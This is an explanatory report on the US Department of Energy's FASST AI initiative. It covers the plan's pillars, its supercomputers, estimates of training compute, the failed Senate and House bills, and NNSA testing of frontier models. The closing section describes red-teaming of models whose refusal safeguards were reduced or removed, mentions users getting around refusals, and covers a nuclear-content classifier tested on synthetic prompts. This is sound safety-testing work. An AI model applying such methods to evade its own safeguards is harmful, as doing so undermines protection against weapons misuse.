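# FASST: the US Department of Energy's plan to build frontier AI for science and national security

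## What FASST proposed and what it was built on

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a US Department of Energy (DOE) initiative to build advanced AI for scientific research, energy and national security. DOE announced it in May 2024 and planned to build it from the data, supercomputers and staff of its laboratories. Congress never passed legislation to establish FASST, and in November 2025 the second Trump administration launched a successor, the Genesis Mission.

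DOE funds energy research and much of US physical science, and is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) traces the department's work back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The department has 17 national laboratories with about 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories; UT-Battelle, for instance, manages Oak Ridge in Tennessee. DOE's Office of Science oversees most of the laboratories that do open research, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the weapons and works against their spread, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

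### From town halls to a roadmap

The idea for a large AI programme came from the laboratories, through town hall meetings like those they had held in 2007 about exascale computers. These machines perform at least a billion billion (10¹⁸) high-precision calculations a second. *AI for Science Town Halls* (Nichols, 2019), a presentation to DOE's computing advisers, reports that more than ten further workshops followed the 2007 meetings, and then the national programme to build the machines. By 2019, Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge, Rick Stevens of Argonne and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley were co-chairing a new set of town halls to look for "the next big thing".

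The three laboratories held four meetings between July and October 2019, in Chicago, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Washington. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI for Science*, the report on the meetings, puts attendance at more than 1,000 scientists and engineers. DOE (2020) later gave a figure of over 1,300, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities. The participants' task was to identify where AI, big data and supercomputing could help science over the next decade. They pointed to better computational models, data analysis and new kinds of observation through computer vision. They surveyed opportunities across many fields but did not yet propose that DOE build one very large model.

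By the summer of 2022, when the laboratories held a second series of workshops, language models had grown enormously and the argument had changed. DOE's report on the workshops, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), said in its abstract that larger scientific models were showing new abilities that could transform how scientists pose and solve problems. The sponsorship had also changed. The 2019 co-chairs all came from Office of Science laboratories, but the NNSA helped guide the 2022 series, and half of the six-person programme committee came from its three weapons laboratories.

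That committee, Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), organised the report around six uses of AI:

- fast approximations of slow simulations, called surrogate models
- foundation models, large models trained on broad data that scientists can adapt to many tasks
- "inverse design", which starts from a wanted property and searches for a material that has it
- the design and control of complex engineered systems
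- robotic laboratories
- programming

Other chapters cover data, hardware, mathematics, software and staff. The chapters on energy and nuclear security each end with a section on the investment needed. Every part of what DOE later called FASST has a counterpart in these chapters.

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). The DOE office in charge was the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which the department had opened in December 2023 in response to a White House executive order on AI. Its director, Helena Fu, told Axios that FASST would take on problems that private companies would not or could not invest in, and that its models would not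 necessarily resemble those that write essays and recommend holidays.

On 16 July 2024 DOE (2024) announced what it called a roadmap. The document is a two-page fact sheet that lists DOE's existing assets, the four "pillars" of the initiative and the benefits the department hoped for. It contains no budget, schedule or milestones.

DOE did not supply them afterwards either. In a request for public comment signed that September, DOE (2024) still called FASST a "proposed" initiative and asked open questions about every pillar, including which data to prepare first and how to allocate computer time. Slides that DOE (2024) showed to one of its scientific advisory committees the same month restate the pillars, again without money or dates. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who kept public notes on the initiative, wrote that he did not know the schedule "because it is not funded". The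 sums quoted for FASST came from the president's budget request and a Senate bill, the Department of Energy AI Act. DOE's stated aim was to build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems, but it never defined a measure of "most powerful" or set a date, so nobody can judge whether the plan is meeting its aim.

### The four pillars

The plan began with data. DOE operates particle accelerators, X-ray light sources, neutron sources and centres for genomics and nanoscience, and describes itself as the leading generator of scientific data, classified and unclassified. FASST would turn these archives into the world's largest high-quality repository of AI-ready data, meaning data that people have cleaned, labelled and documented so that a model can train on it. An X-ray image is of little use to a model unless somebody has recorded the sample, its temperature and the detector settings.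 Often only the scientists who took the measurement know these details, and they may have left. Lockwood glossed "AI-ready" with "whatever that means", which is harsh but fair, because the fact sheet did not define the standard. DOE also promised to open the repository to partners outside government, but it cannot show most of them classified weapons data.

The second part of FASST was computing infrastructure, where DOE had a good record. In the Exascale Computing Project it had worked with chip companies to design components, and it says that some of these are now in the chips that run leading AI models. FASST would make similar agreements with vendors to produce a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers, along with the networks and storage they need. The risk was that manufacturers design for their largest customers, and commercial AI companies now buy far more chips than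 laboratories do. DOE recognised this, and in its September request it asked how to support hardware for science where scientific needs differ from those of ordinary AI products.

Under the third pillar, "safe, secure and trustworthy" models, DOE would train large models on the data from the first pillar using the computers from the second. DOE argued that such models would speed up discovery across all branches of science, and that building them would teach the government how AI systems behave at scale, including how to predict abilities that appear only as models grow. The NNSA was already testing other developers' models for dangerous knowledge. It was unclear whether one model could learn physics and chemistry the way ChatGPT learned English. Text comes in a single form and in huge quantities, while scientific data comes as images, spectra, simulation grids and tables, each with its own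 units and errors.

Divyansh Kaushik, a policy specialist at the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that a model trained on classified data would give adversaries "a single point of attack," because whoever stole it might extract secrets previously stored in many separate places.

The last pillar was applications. DOE's examples include batteries made from abundant materials, cancer drugs, a more efficient electricity grid and maintaining the nuclear stockpile. DOE also planned to connect the models to autonomous laboratories, where software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The results would become new training data for better models, so DOE described the scheme as a cycle.

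Chemists could use the cycle, for example, to look for a solid battery electrolyte that contains less lithium. The electrolyte is the layer that carries charge between a battery's two electrodes.

1. Laboratories collect past measurements of candidate compounds: composition, crystal structure, how the chemists made each one, and how well it conducted. Failed compounds matter as much as good ones, since a model that has seen only successes cannot learn what failure looks like.
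2. A model trained on these records takes the wanted properties and proposes new compounds.
3. Physics simulations on a supercomputer check the most promising proposals and throw out those that would fall apart.
4. Robots make the survivors and measure them.
5. The measurements, good and bad, go back into the dataset, and the model trains on them before the next round.

The cycle can stall at several points. Researchers may be unable to make a compound that looked stable in a simulation. Robots also can't speed up some tests, such as checking whether a battery survives a thousand charges, which takes weeks or months of repeated charging. DOE could cite an early success, a battery material developed with Microsoft that uses 70% less lithium. Axios described it as a proof of concept for AI speeding up discovery. The material is evidence for steps two to four, but not for the larger claim that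 robots can close the loop and keep improving the model.

### Three supercomputers

When DOE announced FASST, it owned the world's fastest computer, Frontier. It now has three exascale machines, but none ranks first in the world. LineShine, a Chinese computer in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November, when the top ten was unchanged, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The speeds below come from TOP500's detailed June list (2026). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations a second.

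| Computer | Laboratory | Main purpose | Chips | Measured speed | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California | Nuclear weapons stockpile | AMD EPYC processors, AMD MI300A accelerators | 1.809 exaflops | 2 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Open science | AMD EPYC processors, AMD MI250X accelerators | 1.353 exaflops | 3 |
| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois | Open science | Intel Xeon Max processors, Intel GPU Max accelerators | 1.012 exaflops | 4 |

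These machines are large even by the standards of commercial AI a few years ago. Frontier has 9,856 nodes (self-contained computers within the machine) with four accelerators each, and Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six each, according to *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026), a study that ran materials simulations on both. Aurora drew nearly 39 megawatts in the benchmark run, and Frontier drew about 25.

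The ranking is based on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen significant digits. Simulations of a star or a warhead need that precision because they repeat a calculation many millions of times and small rounding errors build up. Training a neural network needs much less precision because it consists of many small corrections, and an error in one hardly matters. The Next Platform's *Sometimes The Best AI Accelerator Is The 37,888 GPUs You Already Have* calls double precision "gratuitous overkill" for AI, and notes that Frontier's accelerator runs about four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones.

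The machines rank differently on other benchmarks. On one that mixes high and low precision, Aurora reached 11.6 exaflops and Frontier 11.4, according to DataCentreNews UK. LineShine, which has no separate AI accelerators, reached only 7.92. On a test closer to many real simulations, where the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflops, less than 1% of its headline speed, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

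AI training also depends heavily on the network. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over hundreds, and the chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. Oak Ridge researchers trained language models for materials science on Frontier. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024), which describes that work, rates the machine's network bandwidth as relatively limited compared with that of computers built for AI.

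### How long Frontier would need to train a frontier model

FASST promised "frontier-scale" models, meaning models among the most capable of their time. A short calculation shows how close the existing machines could have come to producing them.

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections afterwards costs about twice as much again. A common rule of thumb allows 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reads 20 trillion tokens and needs

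6 × 10¹² × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure, as well as the other numbers used here. Each of Frontier's accelerators contains two dies, which behave as separate chips, and each die has a peak of 191.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With eight dies in each of its 9,856 nodes, Frontier has 78,848 dies and a peak of about 1.51 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed the training would take 92 days.

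No real training run reaches the peak. Dash and colleagues, who work mostly at Oak Ridge, adapted software written for Nvidia chips to Frontier's AMD ones, searched for the best way to divide a model among the dies, and measured the speed. For a trillion-parameter model they achieved 31.96% of peak. The estimate then becomes

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.51 × 10¹⁹ × 0.3196) ≈ 25 million seconds, or about 288 days.

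The Oak Ridge team ran a trillion-parameter model on Frontier for only ten iterations, enough to measure speed, but The Next Platform reported that Frontier had "just trained" one. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, used the team's paper to correct the headlines. He still thought the work valuable, because it showed that a machine without any Nvidia hardware could train very large models efficiently.

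The 288-day estimate is optimistic, because Dash and colleagues used at most 3,072 dies, about 4% of the machine. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a later study with different software, tested up to 32,768 dies. Efficiency held up well as far as 8,192 dies, where it was still 36% of peak. At 32,768, the dies spent so much time communicating that efficiency fell to 53.5% of its level on 512 dies, or roughly 22% of peak. At that rate, the training would take about 420 days on the whole of Frontier.

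The training method also limits how many dies can be used efficiently. To use more dies, engineers run many copies of the model side by side on different text and combine their corrections after each step. In the Oak Ridge set-up, one copy occupied 512 dies and processed 1,600 text sequences per step. Frontier has room for 154 such copies, which would bring the total batch to about 246,000 sequences per step. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in the training of an open model was about 8,000, and they warn that training can break down when batches get too large. Keeping the total at 8,000 would leave each copy only about 52 sequences per step. Because each copy works like an assembly line with 64 stations, the line would never fill and many dies would be idle.

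Frontier also serves scientists in many fields, whose jobs normally queue for a slot. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes training a language model there on 795 billion tokens, about a twenty-fifth of what the trillion-parameter model would need, in 21 segments of up to 12 hours. A 288-day run would take 576 segments of 12 hours, each using the entire machine while everyone else's work was suspended.

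AI companies were well past this point by then. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, four times the example here. Frontier would need more than three years for it, even at the 32% rate. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10²⁶ was Grok-3, in February 2025, and it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. These figures are estimates because companies seldom publish their own, and Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. The gap in hardware is clearer. By December 2025 the largest AI data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). If GPT-4 took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the range Epoch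 AI suggests, that data centre could train the trillion-parameter model in less than three weeks.

DOE therefore could not have built general frontier-scale models on the computers it had, so the second pillar was a precondition for the third. But Fu had said that general models were not FASST's main aim, and smaller models need far less computing, because under the 20-token rule the computing required grows with the square of the model's size. A scientific model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs a hundredth of the computing of a 1-trillion-parameter model, or about three days on all of Frontier at the Oak Ridge rate. For a model of that size, 2 trillion tokens of clean scientific data would be harder to find than the computing time.

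## The bills, the money and the debate over paying for FASST

DOE needed money to clean its data and buy new computers, and only Congress could provide it. This normally takes two laws. An authorization sets up a programme and may cap its spending, but it provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year (October to September). Different committees write the two laws. Congress often appropriates less than it has authorized, and it can fund a programme whose authorization names no sum.

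The defence act for fiscal 2021 had already given DOE an AI research programme, so it did not need a new law to do research on AI. But FASST was much bigger. The journalist Brian Dabbs (2024) wrote in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that it required Congress to find "millions or even billions of dollars during an election year".

### The Senate bill

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, an independent who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) on 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its fact sheet. The bill named FASST and, unlike the fact sheet, included deadlines. It would have given the energy secretary 180 days to set up FASST as a central programme with the same four pillars, and DOE three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and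 national security. It would also have required DOE to write a strategic plan with short-term and long-term goals.

The bill also came closer than DOE did to defining a frontier model. U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) counts any model with more than a trillion parameters as "frontier AI", which is the size of the model that would have occupied the whole of Frontier for about 288 days. The definition also covers models that exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models", so the threshold rises whenever a company releases a better one.

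Much of the work would have gone to at least eight AI research centres, which the laboratories would have competed to host. Each centre would have had a director, a research goal and a technical plan for reaching it within seven years. The bill would also have required DOE to hire and train at least 500 new researchers, equal to a little over 1% of the laboratories' scientific and technical workforce.

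The bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. Each centre would receive at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, and at least 10% of the total would go to educating and training AI workers. At those minimums, eight centres would cost $240 million a year, and training would cost the same. That would leave about $1.9 billion a year for data, computers, models and applications, which the bill did not break down further.

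For comparison, President Biden requested $61.3 billion for the whole energy and water spending bill in fiscal 2025. DOE usually accounts for about 80% of that bill, which would be about $49 billion. The sum authorized for FASST was about 5% of DOE's share.

Some provisions had little to do with building models. DOE would have used AI to speed up environmental permits for energy projects and studied how much electricity data centres need. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, would have started work on rules for using automation to study requests to connect new power plants to the grid. Manchin said that 2.6 million megawatts of generation were waiting an average of five years for a connection. The permitting provision appealed to Murkowski, who said the bill could help with large energy and mineral projects in Alaska, according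 to her office's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024).

### How the $12 billion disappeared

On 19 November 2024, at its last business meeting of that Congress, the committee approved S. 4664 by voice vote in one batch with dozens of other bills, most of them about land and water. It replaced the bill's original text with a substitute from Manchin and Murkowski, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Business Meeting to Consider Pending Legislation* (2024). Manchin reported the new version to the full Senate two days later.

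The substitute kept FASST, the eight centres and the 500 researchers, but removed the $2.4 billion a year, the minimum for each centre and the 10% share for training.

The committee gave no reason. Senate committees often explain a bill in a written report, but Manchin reported this one without one, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The best clue is in his opening remarks, which the committee published in *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024). He said he was "particularly proud" of the AI bill, then warned that several bills on the agenda would cost the government money. He pointed to a national debt of more than $35 trillion and said he would not agree to advance those bills until someone found a way to pay for them.

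Manchin did not say that the AI bill was one of them, and an authorization costs nothing until appropriators act on it, so the link is a guess. It is plausible because a $12 billion figure would have been awkward for a chairman who had just said this, and a bill without the figure would have been easier to pass in the few weeks left.

If the new version had become law, DOE would have had to open eight centres and hire 500 people with whatever money appropriators gave it. The text no longer authorized spending, except in a new section on foreign visitors to the laboratories. Under that section, DOE's counterintelligence office would assess the risk from visitors whose home countries US intelligence regards as direct threats to national security, and it could spend "such sums as may be necessary" each year until 2032.

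Other, smaller changes would require at least one centre to work on applied energy and the secretary to consider spreading the centres across the country. DOE would also have to share the code and training data from its permitting work with other federal agencies.

### A smaller bill in the House

The House bill, H.R. 9671, followed on 18 September 2024. Its text in *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, does not mention FASST. The bill would have rewritten the section of the 2021 law under which DOE already did AI research. Much of it resembled the Senate bill, including the provisions on AI-ready data, advanced models and robotic laboratories, but it relied more on grants, which were open to universities, companies and non-profit organisations as well as the national laboratories. It would also have required DOE to set up at least one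 test site for energy-efficient data centres.

The House bill authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the yearly amount in the original Senate bill.

| | Senate bill as introduced | Senate bill as reported | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names FASST | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research centres or institutes | At least 8 | At least 8 | At least 2 |
| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 | No number |
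| Yearly authorization for the programme | $2.4 billion | None | $300 million |
| Total | $12 billion over 5 years | None | $1.8 billion over 6 years |
| Minimum for each centre | $30 million a year | None | None |
| Share for training | 10% | None | None |

The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September, with three amendments. According to the committee, one added consultation with state and local governments to a report on energy security, and another added a study of how new data centres affect the public's electricity supply. The committee's list of amendments does not explain the third, a "manager's amendment" from Representative Williams of New York, so it is unclear whether the $300 million changed.

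Supporters hoped to pass AI legislation in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Axios had named the Senate bill as a candidate for passage then in July, and its *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) called the House committee's vote "a key step". Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Manchin also left the Senate that month.

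### No budget for FASST

Congress did not fund FASST through annual appropriations either. President Biden sent Congress his fiscal 2025 request on 11 March 2024, two months before DOE announced FASST. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy and water spending bill on 9 July, and the Senate committee approved its version on 1 August with the report *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024). Congress enacted neither bill and instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, which President Trump signed on 15 March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

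A continuing resolution mostly funds agencies' existing work at the previous year's level. The previous year's spending law predated FASST and contained no budget for it, so Congress never gave FASST its own appropriation. The $12 billion and the $1.8 billion were ceilings in bills that failed, and DOE had to pay for its AI work from its ordinary research and weapons budgets.

### The case for paying

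The committee had debated the initiative at a hearing on advanced computing on 12 September 2024, the same month DOE issued its request for public comment on the plan. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' transcript, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), lists three witnesses: Fu, Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge, and Kaushik, who appeared for American Policy Ventures. Two of them worked for DOE or one of its laboratories. None opposed FASST, and most of the doubts came from the senators.

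Manchin began by comparing China with the United States, using a chart of each country's share of high-quality research papers. The committee used this measure because the US government does not trust China's spending figures. China had 37% of the papers in AI and the United States had 13%. The United States led in quantum computing, by 34% to 15%, and narrowly in high-performance computing. Manchin said this showed "how far we are behind".

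Later in the hearing, Kaushik gave a more careful reading, saying that papers measure who is ahead in basic research. He said American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" in what their best models could do, although the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were very competitive. The chart was also little help in deciding what to fund, because high-performance computing, DOE's speciality, was one of the fields in which the United States was not behind.

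Supporters had a better argument in public-interest science. Manchin named nuclear security, genomics and advanced manufacturing as fields with no established commercial market for AI. Murkowski described a deadly landslide a few weeks earlier in Ketchikan, her home town. Six to eight inches of rain had fallen at the site that day, but a weather station about half a mile away had recorded less than two. She asked how AI could bring such scattered data together. Fu answered that laboratories were already using AI to study thawing permafrost from satellite and sensor data, and that FASST was intended partly to connect separate stores of public data.

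Kaushik said that companies often lack both the data and a short-term reason to build such tools. But he also said that the chip company Nvidia had built a "digital twin" of the Earth that could run millions of simulations of extreme weather. Companies will evidently build some scientific tools without a government programme, but nobody at the hearing offered a way to predict which ones they would not build.

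In another exchange, Senator Angus King of Maine read out a poem about the committee that he had asked ChatGPT to write in the style of the poet Robert Service. He admired it but pointed out that it included a senator from Texas, although the committee had none. Fu used the poem to explain how FASST's models would differ from commercial ones. Commercial models learn from text that people have put on the internet, she said, while DOE's would learn from scientific data of known origin and could follow the laws of physics and biology. She argued that this matters for something like the electricity grid, where a mistake can cause a blackout.

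Her point about the data's origin is sound, since engineers can check a measurement more easily than a web page. But a model trained only on accurate grid measurements can still fail in a storm unlike any in its records, so DOE would have had to test it as thoroughly as a commercial model.

Preparing the data would also have taken a lot of work. Gleason said people underestimate how hard it is to organise and label data for training, and called this the most important part of FASST, though not the most exciting. DOE had already done some of this work without the bill. For a pilot project on permits, it had digitised old environmental reviews, millions of pages by Fu's recollection, and opened them to scientists and companies.

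Manchin entered into the record letters of support from the Energy Sciences Coalition, which campaigns for DOE research, and from the technology companies AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. The companies know the laboratories' computing well but also sell to this market. All three of DOE's exascale computers run on AMD or Intel chips.

### The doubts and the replies

The sponsors defended the cost by saying that DOE already owned most of what it needed. Manchin said at the bill's introduction that using existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would protect taxpayers and save time. This is a good reason to choose DOE over a new agency, but it doesn't explain why the work needed $2.4 billion a year on top of what DOE already had. In July, Kaushik had told Axios that a joint programme would improve communication between the laboratories, a more modest benefit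 that is unlikely to require $12 billion on its own.

FASST may also have overlapped with work at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities. NSF was running a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers access to computers for AI work. Manchin raised the overlap, but he suspected NSF of duplicating DOE. He asked whether the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave NSF money to recreate what the laboratories already did.

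Fu declined to criticise NSF. She said NSF and DOE were complementary, with NSF training people and giving grants across the country and DOE taking on problems that need large teams and large machines. DOE had kept Summit, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, running longer so that researchers could use it through the NSF pilot. Gleason added that laboratory staff helped them use it. Kaushik distinguished the agencies differently, saying that NSF pays for basic research with no near-term use, while DOE aims at "moonshots" and national security.

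Summit is good evidence that the agencies could cooperate. Their roles overlapped more than the witnesses suggested, because DOE also funds plenty of basic research and both bills directed it to support shared data, computing and benchmarks. The House bill addressed this overlap by requiring DOE to coordinate its shared resources with NSF and avoid unnecessary duplication. The Senate bill's section on shared resources had no such requirement.

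The question of whether the laboratories could keep up with industry was harder to answer. Fu acknowledged that companies pay "quite a lot more", and Gleason said that Oak Ridge loses many people to them, though he could not think of specific cases of people leaving for other countries. Kaushik compared the laboratories to a restaurant that has fine knives but still needs excellent chefs.

Fu replied that the mission and the laboratories' unique equipment attract people, and Gleason said that those who stay long term do so because of the mission. The equipment is a weaker draw for AI researchers than for physicists who need a neutron source, because companies now own the largest AI computers. Gleason gave a more practical answer in describing Oak Ridge's work with AMD and Microsoft on software for training a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. Such partnerships let DOE use expertise that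 it cannot afford to hire. Both versions of the Senate bill directed DOE to seek them, but the November version still required 500 new researchers while removing the money set aside for training.

Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, was more worried about theft. He said China was watching nearly every move the laboratories made, and that DOE had failed to take the threat seriously. Fu replied that DOE screens foreign visitors, restricts the projects they can work on and bars participants in talent programmes run by foreign governments. According to the findings in the November bill, about 40,000 foreign citizens received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

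Kaushik wanted tighter protection for sensitive research, but warned against shutting out the people American AI depends on. He said 59% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States, and only about 20% of those had earned their first degree there. He told King that more than half of the AI doctoral graduates who leave the country give its immigration system as the reason, and that many come from allied countries. King suggested attaching a green card, the permit for permanent residence, to foreign students' diplomas. Kaushik said the idea deserved consideration if it came with security checks. The November bill added the checks on visitors but did nothing to make it easier for foreign researchers to stay.

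## Testing frontier models and working with AI companies

DOE was already testing AI companies' models while senators debated what FASST should cost. The NNSA began working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in April 2024, a month before DOE announced FASST. Presidential orders, agreements between agencies and the laboratories' own arrangements with companies gave enough authority for this work without the FASST bills.

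### How a nuclear test works

AI companies test their own models for many dangers, but they can't properly test for nuclear weapons risks. DOE reads the Atomic Energy Act as making weapon design information secret from the moment it exists, even if no government document contains it. A company employee without a security clearance may have no lawful way to check a model's confident answer about a weapon. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* cites the sensitivity of this information as the company's reason for going to the NNSA.

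A model might also work out secrets from public material. President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2024) warned that AI systems had already drawn new insights from redacted documents. It directed DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify.

According to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), companies supply the models for testing, often after reducing or removing the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators can then find out what information the model can provide, which matters because determined users often get around refusals.

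NNSA staff then red-team the model in a secure environment, questioning it as an attacker would to draw out dangerous material. Specialists with clearances have to judge the answers, since only they can tell a correct one from a plausible mistake. Only people with both a clearance and a need to know can see the detailed results. The company receives whatever the NNSA can share at a lower level of secrecy, and the public usually learns only that a test took place. Anthropic's account, for example, omits how much dangerous information Claude could provide.

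### Orders and agreements

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, gave DOE its first general instruction to test AI models. The order gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan a set of evaluation tools and testbeds, and told DOE to carry out the plan as far as its existing appropriations allowed (Federal Register, 2023). The tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as well as threats to infrastructure and energy security, and had to work on models somewhat more capable than those of the day. The order required developers of the largest models to report their own red-teaming results to the Commerce Department, and gave DOE no power over companies.

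DOE and Commerce divided the work in an agreement signed in July and August 2024. Under DOE's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), Commerce would negotiate with companies for access to models on behalf of both departments. DOE would lead the nuclear and radiological tests and offer computers for testing, including classified cloud systems. Helena Fu, who was also responsible for FASST, became DOE's coordinator.

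The National Security Memorandum, issued in October, made the NNSA the government's lead tester of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to DOE's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). It also required DOE to report to the president on these risks annually, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes how the memorandum assigned responsibility for the other risks.

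| Risk | DOE–Commerce agreement, August 2024 | National Security Memorandum, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads, through the NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads unclassified tests; DOE also tests, including with classified material | Commerce runs voluntary tests; Homeland Security is responsible for classified work with other agencies |
| Cyber | Commerce leads unclassified tests | Commerce runs voluntary tests; the National Security Agency (NSA) also tests |
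| Autonomy | Commerce leads unclassified tests | Commerce runs voluntary tests |

The nuclear row is the only simple one. Several agencies have expertise in biology and computer security, but only DOE designs nuclear weapons.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the order's instruction to DOE to build the tools. The agreement with Commerce stayed in effect because DOE had signed it under the law that created DOE. It runs until August 2029 unless either department withdraws with 30 days' notice, but it is not legally binding and provides no money.

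None of this testing was part of FASST, because the president gave the job directly to the NNSA. However, DOE said that the memorandum "builds on" FASST, and the memorandum's instruction to build large facilities for frontier AI resembled FASST's plan for new computers.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the Commerce Department brought the testers together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), chaired the group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

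- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- DOE and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state was one of the ten laboratories, according to PNNL (2024). TRAINS members were to develop new tests and to jointly assess risks and red-team models. TRAINS put the National Security Memorandum into practice. It drew on the same laboratories as FASST but was not a FASST project.

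The taskforce continued under the new administration. NIST reported in May 2026 that people from more than ten agencies were taking part and regularly gave CAISI feedback on its evaluations. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

That total gives little indication of DOE's contribution, because CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations involved the taskforce or covered nuclear risks. DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* says that the taskforce has not disclosed its benchmarks and that CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. TRAINS is clearly still operating, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

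### Anthropic and the nuclear classifier

The best-documented result of DOE's testing is a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) that looks for dangerous nuclear content in users' conversations with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) explains that the hard part is telling a legitimate nuclear researcher from somebody trying to learn how to build a bomb.

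The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They solved this with invented examples:

1. After a year of red-teaming Claude, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's staff could read.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
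3. Anthropic generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the test.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed worrying prompts, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the worrying ones, so about 73% of the test prompts were worrying (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

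Real traffic differs greatly from the test because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would catch about 95 of the worrying conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A test of 300 prompts would include only about 80 harmless ones, too few to detect an error rate that low, so the perfect score on harmless prompts is encouraging but doesn't show that false alarms will be rare in use.

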